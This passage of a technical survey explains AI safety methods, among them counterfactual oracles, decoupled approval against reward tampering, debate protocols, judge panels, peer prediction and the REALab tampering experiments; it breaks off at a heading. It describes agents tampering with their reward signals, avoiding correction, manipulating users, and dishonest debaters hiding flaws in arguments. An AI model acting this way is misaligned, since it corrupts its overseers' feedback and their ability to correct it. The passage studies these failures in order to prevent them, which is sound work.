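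Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread answers but not on published ones.

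A predictor scored on published answers would instead have settled on 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast is perfectly accurate, but it is 75% higher than the profit the company would have made if left alone.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it works well as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a forecast of a future risk ought to make itself false, since people who read it can prevent the harm. (In that paper's variant, answers are erased only in the model the system plans with, so nobody has to discard a real answer.) Such a forecast is less useful to investors because, in the example, the actual profit is 30% higher than the published forecast.

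The scheme also limits what people can ask. An oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. People also cannot respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Finally, the automated scorer has to be safe from manipulation. The lottery does not ensure this, so it remains an assumption about the channel.

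*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to whole training runs. It requires that training never reward or select a predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. Those later events may enter only as ordinary observations in the dataset for a future run. The paper proves that training under this rule is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare among the candidates. Its argument that they are rare is informal.

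People still read the deployed predictor's answers, so Bengio and colleagues add a consistency condition. The released value must remain the predictor's best estimate after it takes the release into account. In the profit example, 10.5 meets the condition and 6 doesn't. Other questions may have several consistent values, or none. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that any rule for choosing among several values leaves room for a capable system to steer towards outcomes it favours. It proposes removing that choice but letting the answers still influence people, since that is why people consult an oracle.

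*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests instead asking the predictor what would happen if its output had no effect. This avoids the lottery, but if the hypothetical contradicts the training data, any probability could count as a valid answer.

### Planning with the current reward function

A system that acts in the world may be able to change its reward function. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a grid containing rocks and diamonds, where movable words determine which objects earn reward. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard learner finds that it can push the reward word to make rocks earn reward, and then collect them. Its first action can affect later rewards in two ways, by changing the positions of the objects and by changing the reward function.

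The proposed remedy is for the system to simulate where each plan would lead and score the simulated results with the current reward function. A system planning at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the future state at time t and Θ is the setting of the reward function. The system would score higher if Θ_k were different, but Θ_k is fixed before it acts, so no plan can change it. The experiment used a version that learns from experience instead of simulating plans. It learned separate estimates of future success at collecting rocks and at collecting diamonds, and maximised the one that matched the current reward function. The standard learner collected more reward, but this version did much better at collecting diamonds.

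Whether a system accepts correction can depend on how it plans, as the 2021 analysis by Everitt and colleagues shows with a variant of the grid. The reward function starts out wrong, favouring rocks, and a user corrects it if the system passes by. One kind of planner foresees that the correction would change its later behaviour, which would score badly under its current reward function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another kind plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, even if that function is changed. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

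Even the second planner is safe only if the reward function has no direct effect on the world. If others could inspect the reward function, for instance, the system might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. The same analysis describes a design closer to the oracle, in which the system pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The system then gains nothing by manipulating the user, but it still has a reason to learn what the user wants, possibly by unpleasant means such as forceful interrogation.

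Holding the standard fixed also doesn't stop a system from changing people as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that scores everything by his initial preferences will push him into poetry. He comes to hate being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him. The assistant never had a reason to change his preferences, but fulfilling his original ambition required changing them.

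Planning with the current reward function has a more practical limitation when the rewards come from a person. Rohin Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter that the system would have to ask the user about each action before trying it. A learning system has to try many actions to explore, and nobody can answer that many questions.

### The decoupled approval algorithm

Uesato and colleagues begin with an impractical scheme in which a system describes an action it might take, a person scores the description, and the system acts only afterward. Even an action that would tamper with the scores can't corrupt its own score, because the system hasn't taken it yet. Decoupled approval aims to give the same protection without making the system wait for a score before it acts.

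Let π be the policy, which gives each action a probability in each situation, and let θ be its adjustable parameters. The policy-gradient version of the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current situation, s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy. Separately, draw a query k from the same policy for the same situation.
3. Carry out a, which leads to a new situation, s′.
4. Ask the judge to rate k, and receive the score d = δ(s, k) + c(s′). Here δ(s, k) is the judge's true approval of k, and c(s′) is whatever the new situation adds to the score.
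5. Change θ by α × d × ∇log π(k | s), where α is a small step size.

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(k | s) makes k more likely. Step 5 therefore reinforces the query k in proportion to its score and does not directly affect the action a. If k always equaled a, this would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

Drawing k from the current policy concentrates the judge's effort on actions the system is likely to take. Sometimes k will happen to be the same as a, which is harmless because the proof assumes that the two draws are independent, not that they differ.

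### Why the corruption averages to zero

The average update, leaving out the step size, has two parts:

E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) × ∇log π(k | s)]

The first part is what training on honest ratings would give. In the second, c(s′) depends on the action a but not on the query k. Since the algorithm drew a and k independently, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

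The last factor is always zero. The gradient of log π(k | s) is ∇π(k | s) divided by π(k | s). Its average is the sum, over all possible queries, of this ratio times the probability π(k | s). The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of ∇π(k | s), which is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is 0.

A bonus that is the same whichever action the policy asks about pushes towards each action in proportion to how often the policy asks about it. These pushes cancel because a policy can't make every action more likely at once.

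The judge doesn't need to know which actions tamper or how, and the bonus from tampering can be any size. This is an advantage over detecting and penalising tampering, because a detector leaves the incentive in place for any case it misses.

The theorem concerns the average update, though, and guarantees less about where training ends up. Uesato and colleagues proved that the average update never reduces expected approval for a policy that mixes two fixed strategies. They could not prove that training a neural network reaches the best policy, because ordinary policy-gradient training has no such guarantee, even with honest scores.

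### A worked example

Suppose that a system can choose between two actions. "Work" has an approval of 1. "Tamper" has an approval of 0, but carrying it out adds 5 to the next score the judge gives. The policy currently chooses each half the time, so these four cases are equally likely:

| Action carried out | Query | Approval of the query | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
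| Tamper | Work | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the feedback is always about the action the system just took, so only the first and last rows apply. Work scores 1 and Tamper scores 5, so training makes tampering more common.

Decoupled training uses all four rows. Feedback averages (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 for queries about Work and (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 for queries about Tamper. Both averages are inflated by 2.5, but their difference is the true gap of 1, so training makes Work more common. With two actions, the average push towards Work is the product of the two probabilities and the gap in average feedback. This is 0.25 × (1 − 5) = −1 for ordinary training and 0.25 × (3.5 − 2.5) = 0.25 for decoupled training.

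The individual pushes, in the order of the table, are 0.5, 3, 0 and −2.5, and some are much larger in size than their average. With the plain algorithm above, it takes about 60 samples for the random error in the average to shrink to the size of the average. If the bonus were 50 instead of 5, it would take about 5,000. Practical algorithms reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from each score, but a large bonus can still slow learning considerably, even though it never changes the average direction.

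Decoupled feedback can also favour work when tampering replaces the rating instead of adding a bonus to it. In an example from the Alignment Newsletter, an assistant rewrites the file that stores its user's ratings to show maximal satisfaction. Suppose Tamper replaces any rating with 5. Queries about Work then average (1 + 5)/2 = 3, and queries about Tamper average (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The gap shrinks to 0.5 but still favours Work. It shrinks further as tampering becomes more common, and a system that always tampered would learn nothing, since every query would score 5.

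### The Q-learning version

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how good each action is and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Drawing the query separately is not enough to protect Q-learning. Uesato and colleagues show this with an example much like the one above, in which the good action has an approval of 1, and the bad one has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the score.

Suppose the bad action has the higher estimate. The system then usually takes the bad action and usually asks about it too, so the bad action's estimate settles near 10. The rare queries about the good action score 11, so the good action's estimate slowly rises. Once it is the higher of the two, the system switches to the good action and the bonus disappears. Queries about the good action are now frequent and score 1, so its estimate falls quickly. The bad action's estimate stays high because the system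 now seldom asks about it, and it is soon the higher of the two again.

The two draws are independent at any given moment, but both depend on the current policy, which keeps changing. Over the whole of training, queries about the bad action therefore coincide with the bonus, although neither causes the other. A causal diagram with no path from the query to the bonus would not reveal the problem, because the policy influences both.

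The correction divides the size of each update by the probability of the query, so rare queries count for more. With this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected version favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs for the uncorrected version and none for Q-learning without decoupling. The policy-gradient version, which doesn't need the correction, did so in 95 runs.

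### When the bonus depends on the question

The proof requires the bonus to be the same for every query. The No Free Lunch theorem means that some condition of this kind is necessary, but Uesato and colleagues consider this one too strong for many real settings. To see what happens in the example without this condition, let p be the probability that the policy tampers.

| Which ratings get the bonus of 5 | Score for Work | Score for Tamper | Training favours |
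|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings after the system tampers | 1 + 5p | 5p | Work |
| Only ratings of Tamper, after the system tampers | 1 | 5p | Work if p is below 0.2 |
| All ratings of Tamper, whatever the system did | 1 | 5 | Tamper |

The middle row describes what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the scores only for queries about themselves. At p = 0.5, Work scores 1 and Tamper scores 2.5, so training makes tampering more common. If the policy tampers less than 20% of the time, training makes tampering rarer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee may hold as long as the probability of such actions stays small, but they leave the proof to future work.

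The threshold is the gap in approval divided by the bonus, which is 0.2 here. A bonus of 50 would lower it to 0.02. A system that got better at tampering would therefore have a smaller margin, even if it tampered no more often.

Changes in preference may often take this form. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob comes to like conspiracy theories after seeing some, so he rates them higher but not everything else. Decoupling would discourage a recommender from showing him conspiracy theories only while it rarely showed them. By contrast, the proof does cover an assistant that puts its user in a good mood and so raises every later rating by the same amount.

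### Why the proof does not cover persuasive text

In the last row of the table, the bonus comes from the query, whether or not the system tampered. Tamper scores 5 and Work scores 1, as in ordinary training, so decoupling gives no protection.

This case seems more plausible for a language model than for a robot. A language model's query is a piece of text that the judge has to read in order to rate it, whereas a robot's query is a short description of a movement, which is quite different from making the movement. In the earlier example, a coding assistant patches a bug hastily and writes a confident report. Decoupled training would send one report to the user and show the judge another, drawn independently from the same policy. The second report would be just as confident, and the judge would be just as likely to believe it.

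This conclusion is an inference from the conditions of the proof, not a theorem in the paper. If the wording of query k adds b(k) to its score, the average update gains the term E[b(k) × ∇log π(k | s)]. This term equals the gradient of the average of b(k), so training pushes the policy towards whatever wording sways the judge most. If we instead treat the judge's approval as mistaken but uncorrupted, the proof applies, but it guarantees only that training optimizes for the mistaken approval.

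A designer could show the judge a neutral description of each answer instead of the answer itself. This might well help, but the protection would then come from the description being neutral, and someone or something would have to write it accurately.

### Rating actions that nobody tried

Decoupled approval recovers the judge's true opinion of each action, including any mistakes in that opinion. In the worked example, suppose the tampering action appears to the judge as "update the rating service". The judge takes this for useful maintenance and gives it an approval of 1.5 instead of 0. Queries about Work still average 3.5, but queries about Tamper now average 4. The gap of 0.5 in favour of tampering accurately reflects the judge's mistaken opinion.

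The theory assumes that the judge knows the world well enough for the best-rated action at each step to lead to the best long-term result. This assumption matters a lot in myopic optimisation, where the system looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases users immediately but makes them distrust later recommendations. A myopic system will always choose clickbait unless the judge's ratings already account for the lost trust.

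Decoupling makes the judge's task harder in one respect. In ordinary training, the judge can look at what happened after the action it is evaluating. When the query differs from the action, the judge can see only what followed from the action and has to imagine where the query would have led. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but it did not arise in their experiments in REALab, a simulated world, because approval came from a network trained on the true rewards.

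The judge must allow for what the system would do next, like the person comparing partial routes in the previous section. Ideally, ratings would therefore assume that the system keeps acting on its current policy, and would change as that policy improved, but Uesato and colleagues note that people may find it unnatural to rate this way. Their simulated judge instead approximated ratings that assume the best possible behaviour afterwards.

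Designers can make rating easier by choosing larger actions. A person can more easily judge whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether it should apply a certain force to its left wheel. But a large action may contain many small ones, which leaves more room for tampering within a single step. Having the system look only one step ahead then offers less protection, so decoupling becomes more important.

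Shah argues that the assumption about the judge is fairly weak in another respect, because the judge doesn't have to recognise tampering. If an assistant proposes to rewrite its ratings file, the user only has to notice that this won't help with the task, not that it would corrupt later feedback. That seems right for tampering that looks pointless, but it is less reassuring when the tampering also does something useful or appears to.

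Shah also points out that decoupling does not prevent the first instance of tampering. A system that learns from experience has to tamper at least once before training can avoid reinforcing it. In the experiments, the feedback mechanism was restored at the start of each episode. Outside a simulation, a system that accidentally rewrote its own reward function's source code once might never receive an accurate score again. Decoupling is therefore better suited to tampering that does a little damage each time than to tampering that does it all at once.

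These proofs do not show how a judge can evaluate a proposal whose consequences are hard to foresee. Uesato and colleagues suggest having the trained system assist its own judge, or having two AI systems debate the proposal in front of the judge.

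## Theory of critics, panels of judges and judges that answer first

If the judge has to read a persuasive answer to rate it, asking the judge about a different answer doesn't help. Designers can instead let the judge read the answer and try to counteract its influence by adding a critic, using a panel of judges, or having the judge work out its own answer first.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, and their answers may match. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one system gains the other loses. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

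Swaying the judge still earns reward in this game, so the method relies on truth having an advantage. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat this as an empirical question.

The earlier coding assistant example shows roughly how strong a critic has to be. A careful repair scored 0.7, and a hasty patch with a confident report scored 0.9 although it worked only 20% of the time. Suppose that 0.2 of the hasty patch's score came from patches that worked and 0.7 from broken ones that the judge accepted. A critic that exposes a share c of those broken patches lowers the score to 0.9 − 0.7c, so the careful repair scores higher once c exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. But the critic also earns reward for persuading the judge to reject working code. If it does so for 40% of the code that works, it has to expose more than 57% of the broken patches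 for the careful repair to score higher.

### Narrowing a claim to one checkable step

A judge who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check a well-chosen part of it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some large number. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to seven, so at least one count is false. Bob picks a false count, and Alice has to split its range in the same way.

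| Range | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check some additions and whether 15 is prime. A count up to a billion would take about 30 halvings. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how disputes about software can narrow in a similar way. A critic says that a function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, the critic disputes what one library call does, and the programmer cites the documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version of the library, a point the judge can settle without understanding the rest of the code.

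### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues also analysed debate with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. They replaced the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

On its own, H can solve only the problems in the class P. If a system can show H a proposed solution, H can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If a second system can reply, Alice wins on question q when there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) favours her for every reply y. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the question, debate can solve the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it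 takes. PSPACE includes counting primes and playing a turn-limited game of Go perfectly.

Every problem in PSPACE provably has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate gives the right answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of bits of the debate the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed amount of reading.

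These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and worry in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Bob's refutation rests on a true premise that the judge rejects, Alice can win with a lie.

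"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players who could see the whole image argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, while the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. The honest player won only 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so every statement they made was true.

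### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power soon proved to matter. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number has factors, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but reliably telling which one would let the honest debater factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. So the honest debater can only say that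 there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the judge could learn that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than factors. They found no such difference in their physics debates. In those debates, a dishonest debater could start with a false answer and pick a related claim that would be true if the answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. After repeating this many times, the debater would have many plausible but false claims from which almost anything follows.

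If the judge checks a single step, an honest argument always passes and an obfuscated one almost always does. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, there are a million possible endpoints. If only one of them contains the flaw, an opponent who has to guess will find it about once in a million debates.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search at random, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to roughly the problems whose solutions have a complete proof that a checker could verify. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind, since an expert's confidence may rest on concepts and experience that take a lot of work to explain to a layperson.

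### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument. In the simplest version, Alice writes every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs a little more than T steps of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

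This result requires Bob. Some theorems show that a weak checker can verify the work of a single, much more powerful system, but they don't hold when the steps depend on human judgements that the checker can only look up. Having two systems compete makes efficient checking possible in that case too.

The proof assumes that there is a complete argument people could check, that it is short enough to write down, and that the debaters can predict how people would judge each step. In the software example, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Requiring the whole argument to be short enough to write down gives up one of the main attractions of debate, that two systems could examine a small part of a much longer argument.

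The theorem needs a further assumption when human judgements vary. Suppose an assistant is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and predicts that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters vote, and the assistant wins if the result is close enough to 75%. But small errors that pass this test could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that changing the probability of every judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final conclusion by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K².

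The number of human judgements needed can be impractically large even though it doesn't grow with T. In the published protocol with K = 1, the judge samples one human judgement about 20 million times, although a tighter analysis could presumably reduce this. The proof also treats human judgement as the standard of correctness, and the 2023 paper leaves open what happens when people are wrong about some steps.

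### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper with the software example returns to debates that explore only part of an argument, but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

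Each round compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. Alice earns reward in proportion to the discrepancy if she correctly predicted its direction, and loses reward if she predicted it wrongly. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice obfuscates by offering ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one that is very probably true and correctly says that Bob's estimate is too low, but he is off by only 0.1, so she earns little. If she does the same with ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

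Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for each side:

- An honest Alice can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. She must know the answer to every subclaim.
- For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor.

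Together, these mean that Alice does best by answering correctly on almost all questions, provided that Bob responds well to whatever strategy she adopts.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its subclaims, one randomly placed error gives each subclaim a 5% chance of being wrong but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 20. (The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.) Only the guarantee for an honest Alice requires stability. If her argument is true but unstable, the protocol rejects it because it can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

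The bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find him some other way. Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models with this protocol in *When Debate Fails*, but the models did not reach the behaviour that the theory predicts.

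Barnes raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the method. She praised the theory but said it doesn't solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell long, fragile but honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. How often true conclusions have stable arguments is still an open question.

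Irving mentioned two other conditions in the same discussion. Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of the same model. Otherwise, a stronger Alice could use arguments that he can't answer. Systematic human bias is also a problem under any rules, because debate is a shortcut for an enormous evaluation that people could in principle carry out in full. If their bias would make the full evaluation wrong, the shortcut is unreliable too.

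### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. After Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or dispute one of the subclaims.

Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least one-sixth of all the papers as support. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two-thirds and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding an error. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, so Bob might have to check all 50. He objects that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses.

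The first argument has ρ = 4, so over three such rounds Bob has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of reaching a false claim. About 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. With 99 papers or subclaims in each round, an exhaustive search would have to check 970,299 endpoints.

In this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To handle more fragile arguments, future protocols will have to assume something about how people judge.

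### Learning what the judge will accept

Most of this theory is about what happens when the debaters play well, and little of it is about how they learn to. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards at first. They see one verdict after each debate and never learn the true answer.

In some constructed problems, debaters who compete can't learn the right answers at all, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose statements based on what they will learn from the verdict, even if that makes one of them lose the argument.

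Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For any constant d above 1, there are problems where the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, a good method's error rate eventually approaches the share of wrong labels. The problems above are worst cases, so they don't show how sensitive language models would be to wrong verdicts, but they do show that a judge's error rate sets no general upper limit on the error rate of the debaters it trains.

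### Panels of judges

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several people may judge a debate better than one person whose beliefs interfere with their judgment. Whether the vote helps depends on why the judges make mistakes.

Suppose three judges each accept 40% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept a wrong answer 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. Now suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half don't, and each judge independently accepts 70% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge still accepts 40% overall, but all three now accept (0.7³ + 0.1³)/2 = 17.2%. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, all three accept 0.7³ = 34.3%.

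| Wrong answers | One judge accepts | A majority accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 40% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| Half look plausible | 40% | 40.6% | 17.2% |
| All look plausible | 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |

In the last two rows, a majority vote is slightly worse than a single judge. Requiring all three judges to agree still helps, but it also rejects more right answers. If each judge independently accepts 90% of right answers, all three accept only 72.9%.

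Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, states the general result. Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let q_i(s) be the probability that judge i accepts it. Assume that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as s rises, and that the judges' errors are independent among answers with the same s. If FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, then for a panel that must be unanimous:

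FPR(panel) = E[q_1(s) × … × q_N(s)] ≥ FPR_1 × … × FPR_N

In the example, the inequality is 17.2% ≥ 6.4%. It holds because the judges tend to accept the same plausible answers. If the judges also share other sources of error, a unanimous panel does even worse.

Zhou proves a related result for any monotone rule, where an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Majority votes, unanimity and weighted votes with positive weights are all monotone. As long as the rule accepts an answer that every judge accepts, its chance of accepting a wrong answer can't fall as s rises, and is at least q_1(s) × … × q_N(s). So if every judge is almost certain to accept a particular kind of wrong answer, the panel is too.

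In the model, all the judges respond to a single scale of plausibility, but panels can still help when different errors fool different judges. If false citations fool only one judge and arithmetic errors fool only another, a panel that accepts an answer only when every judge does will reject both kinds of answer. For each kind of wrong answer that the policy can learn to produce, the panel needs at least one judge that rejects it. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee this. Zhou found that a unanimous panel of three model families accepted more than half of the wrong answers from a trained policy.

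### Judges that answer first

A judge can solve the problem itself instead of relying on how plausible the policy's answer seems. It commits to its own answer before using the policy's, and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match exactly.

Suppose the policy's answer a is wrong, and let S be the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only if S = a, in which case S is wrong too. So the judge can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong:

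FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on problems where the policy is wrong)

If the judge solves 93% of those problems, it accepts at most 7% of the wrong answers. It usually accepts fewer, because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. If the judge's wrong answers match the policy's one time in five, the judge accepts 1.4% of the policy's wrong answers.

This step holds even if the judge has seen the policy's answer and been swayed by it. Independence matters because it prevents the policy from raising the judge's error rate by writing more persuasively, and because it lets designers measure that rate by having the judge solve the problems alone. If a judge solves 93% of problems on its own but accepts 30% of the wrong answers, its supposedly independent answers must depend on the policy's.

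The bound uses the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong, which may be harder than average. Suppose the policy fails on 10% of problems, and the judge solves 60% of those and about 97% of the rest. The judge's overall accuracy is 93%, but the bound on its false-positive rate is 40%.

Training can make this worse, because a policy also earns reward for matching the judge's mistakes. If the policy learned to predict the judge's answer to every problem, the judge would accept all of its answers, including the wrong ones. The policy would then resemble the human simulator in the vault example, which reported whatever people would believe. The damage would still be limited, because the policy would be wrong only where the judge was, on 7% of problems in this case. A judge that only scores the answers it sees could accept every wrong answer, so the share of answers accepted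 can exceed the share that are right by as much as the policy's error rate, or 80 percentage points for a policy that is right 20% of the time.

The method also gives no reward for a right answer to a problem that the judge gets wrong, so it is a poor way to train a policy to surpass its judge. Debate is meant for that situation. The method works only with answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, because two good essays or two working programs will rarely be identical. A judge could still write its own program before rating the policy's, but it would then have to decide whether the two were equally good, and the bound would no longer apply.

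### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores each answer by how well it helps to predict what other people say, so it doesn't need a judge who can solve the problem. It comes from crowdsourcing, where organisers want honest answers to questions they can't check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating and training language models, aiming to resist deception by models stronger than their supervisors.

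Suppose two people grade the same essays, half of which are good, and each judges an essay correctly 80% of the time. If both report honestly, their grades agree 68% of the time, because both grades depend on the essay's quality. A grader who answers at random agrees with the other only half the time, and one who calls every essay good gives no information about the other's grade.

But the graders could also call every long essay good and every short one bad. Each grade would then predict the other perfectly without measuring quality. Peer prediction therefore has much the same weakness as a panel. It can reward honesty when truth is what the answers mainly have in common, but a shared bias or an agreement to lie can make false answers predict one another even better than true ones.

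## Experiments in simulated worlds where tampering can be counted

The proofs above show what training encourages under stated assumptions, but not how often a training run ends in tampering. To count such cases, experimenters need both the score the judge gave and the score the learner received. A simulator can record both, while outside a simulation experimenters often have only the score the learner received.

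### Feedback stored in blocks

Most simulators send the reward to the learner, or agent, through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. REALab, a platform that researchers at DeepMind built in 2020, instead sends it through the positions of two blocks in a three-dimensional world of walls, gates and apples. The agent controls a figure in that world and can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object.

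The score is the position of an "offset" block minus the position of a "base" block. As an illustration, suppose the base block is at 0 and the judge awards 1 point. The simulator puts the offset block at 1, so the agent reads a score of 1. If the agent moves the offset block to 50, it reads 50, but only until the simulator repositions the block to write the next score. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −20, it reads 1 − (−20) = 21. Every later score is also 20 points too high, because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. Moving the offset block represents misleading a person once, and moving the base block represents permanently changing how the person rates.

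The experimenters judge each agent by its true return, the total reward it earned, which the agent never sees. They measure tampering as the gap between the score written to the blocks and the score read from them. *REALab* cautions that this gap shows that feedback was corrupted, but not why. An agent that bumps into a block on its way to an apple can produce the same gap as one that has learned to move blocks for points. The paper therefore recommends comparing every agent with a baseline.

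### The Unlock Door results

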